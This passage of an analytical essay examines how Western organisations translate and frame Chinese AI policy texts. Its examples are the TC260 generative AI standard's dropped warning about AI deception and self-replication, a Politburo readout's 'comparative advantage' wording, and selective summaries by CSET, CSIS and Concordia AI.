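AI Safety in China confirmed that the sentence did not return in the final standard, which focuses on the harms of systems already in use. The national standard is formally a recommendation, but in practice companies have to follow it because they must submit evidence such as keyword lists and test data when they register a service. So the warning appears in the less authoritative text, not in the one companies work with.

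Even in February 2024, the standard did little to back up the warning. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* points out that the main text gave no further details. The 31 risks that companies had to test for did not include deception or biological weapons, and ChinaTalk's explainer calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line."

The removal has at least two possible explanations. The drafters may have decided that these dangers were not urgent, or wanted a national standard to contain only requirements a company could test. The drafts alone don't show which is right.

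### How foreign readers used the sentence

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (July 2024) quotes the part about deception and self-replication as its first example of a "clear acknowledgment of long-term security risks" by Chinese scholars and policymakers. The passage does not mention that the draft national standard, which had been public for two months by then, did not include the sentence. The quotation was accurate, and the February document had not been withdrawn. But a reader would naturally assume that the committee was moving towards rules on these risks, when its latest draft had moved away from them.

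The timing of the translations may have contributed to this. CSET published the version with the warning in April 2024 and the version without it in December, so for eight months anyone who followed the standard only through CSET's English texts could not read the draft that dropped the warning.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of which Chinese bodies could work with the American and British AI safety institutes, gives a fuller account. It recommends TC260 as a partner on standards and reports both the warning and its disappearance. It is also the account that wrongly attributes the warning to "an initial draft". This mistake weakens the case for cooperation, because a warning the committee had published carries more weight than one that appeared only in a draft.

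Readers with other interests noticed other parts of the February document. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, published the same day, focused on content control and on a rule that kept companies from building services on unregistered American models. CSET's introduction singled out one "notable addition" since the draft, a requirement to assess the hardware and software supply chain, but left out the warning about deception and weapons, which was just as new. A security analyst and a safety researcher could each have described the document accurately without mentioning the other's main point.

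Advocates of cooperation can reply that the committee moved the subject to another series of documents rather than dropping it. China Media Project reported that the committee's September 2024 framework includes the risk of AI competing with humans for control. According to China Daily, a newer version adds a principle of ultimate human control and lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing explained the principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival. This is fair evidence that Chinese officials take such risks seriously, but it doesn't show that companies must test for them, because the framework is voluntary.

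### Two texts from 2026

The LessWrong post and Concordia AI gave opposite interpretations of a clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 about exploring development paths for general AI. The post replaced the verb with "declares" and presented the clause as a commitment, while Concordia AI emphasized "exploring" and read it as a hedge.

Concordia's reading is closer to the Chinese because it accounts for the whole clause. A hawk could fairly reply that governments seldom explore a path they don't want to follow.

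The other text is the readout of a Politburo study session on future industries in January 2026. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* has a translated title urging China to use its "comparative advantages", but the summary below it has "competitive". The Chinese is 比较优势, the ordinary economic term for comparative advantage. It means specialising in what one does relatively well, which can benefit both sides of a trade, whereas a competitive advantage is an edge over rivals. Quoting only the summary would therefore make Xi sound more combative than quoting the title.

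### Choosing what to translate

Chinese state media choose what to report before any translator sees a text. According to ChinaTalk, a Politburo study session lasts about two hours, and most of that is an expert's lecture that officials have helped prepare and rehearse. Xinhua covered Zheng's lecture at the April 2025 session in one sentence, without reporting what he said. ChinaTalk found that he had earlier called AI a double-edged sword and warned that technology had caused disasters. It is not known whether he told the Politburo the same, so neither camp can quote him as saying it there.

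Translators then choose what to put in their introductions, which busy readers may read instead of the text. CSET's introduction begins its account of the speech with "the importance of China achieving superiority in AI", taken from half of one sentence in the speech. It then covers chips and scientific research and adds that Xi "mentioned AI risks in his speech as well", but omits international cooperation. The key takeaways from CSIS cover policy support, education, regulation, early warning and cooperation, but omit the phrase about winning an advantage. Both institutions mainly serve people concerned with policy and security in Washington, so their missions alone don't explain the difference.

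The choice of documents can matter more than the summaries. CSET had the Politburo readout in English within two days, but took 11 months to translate the final generative AI standard after it appeared online. A long technical document takes longer to translate than a page and a half of Xi's remarks, but the delay still means that English readers see Chinese leaders' ambitions sooner than the rules Chinese companies have to obey.

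Concordia selects material about safety. The issue of its newsletter that covered the Politburo session also covered whistleblower protection in a scholars' draft AI law, existential risk, safety at Alibaba, and AI's role in biological threats. It discussed an essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, which addresses AI in part of one paragraph. Concordia thought Chen's use of the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" suggested concern about loss of control. That is a stretch, given that Sheehan reads the slogan as mostly about national security. Concordia also reported that Chen, in the same paragraph, accuses advanced nations of maliciously blocking countries that are trying to catch up, which a hawk could quote instead.

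Organisations that serve business translate other kinds of documents. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, produced *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), which explains a document on AI ethics. The document's nine principles include keeping humans in control, protecting privacy and rejecting monopolies. A European company preparing to sell AI in China needs to know all nine, while a campaigner for safety cooperation would probably quote only the one on human control.

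Specialised translation is reasonable because nobody can translate everything, and the focus is usually clear to readers. The newsletter AI Safety in China has its subject in its title, and CSET states openly whom it serves. Concordia can also argue that the new words in a formulaic text matter most, and "unprecedented" was new. But specialised translation becomes misleading when someone treats one such organisation's output as a fair sample of what Chinese officials write.

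The size of this bias is harder to establish. The comparison of Chinese and English texts in CSIS's archive is useful evidence that selection and framing matter more than inaccurate translation, but it covers one archive and can't show whether security, safety and commercial translators have different biases. A better test would take every AI document that China's central authorities published in a given year and record which ones each organization translated and how long it took. Comparing the subjects of the translated and untranslated documents would show what English readers are missing.
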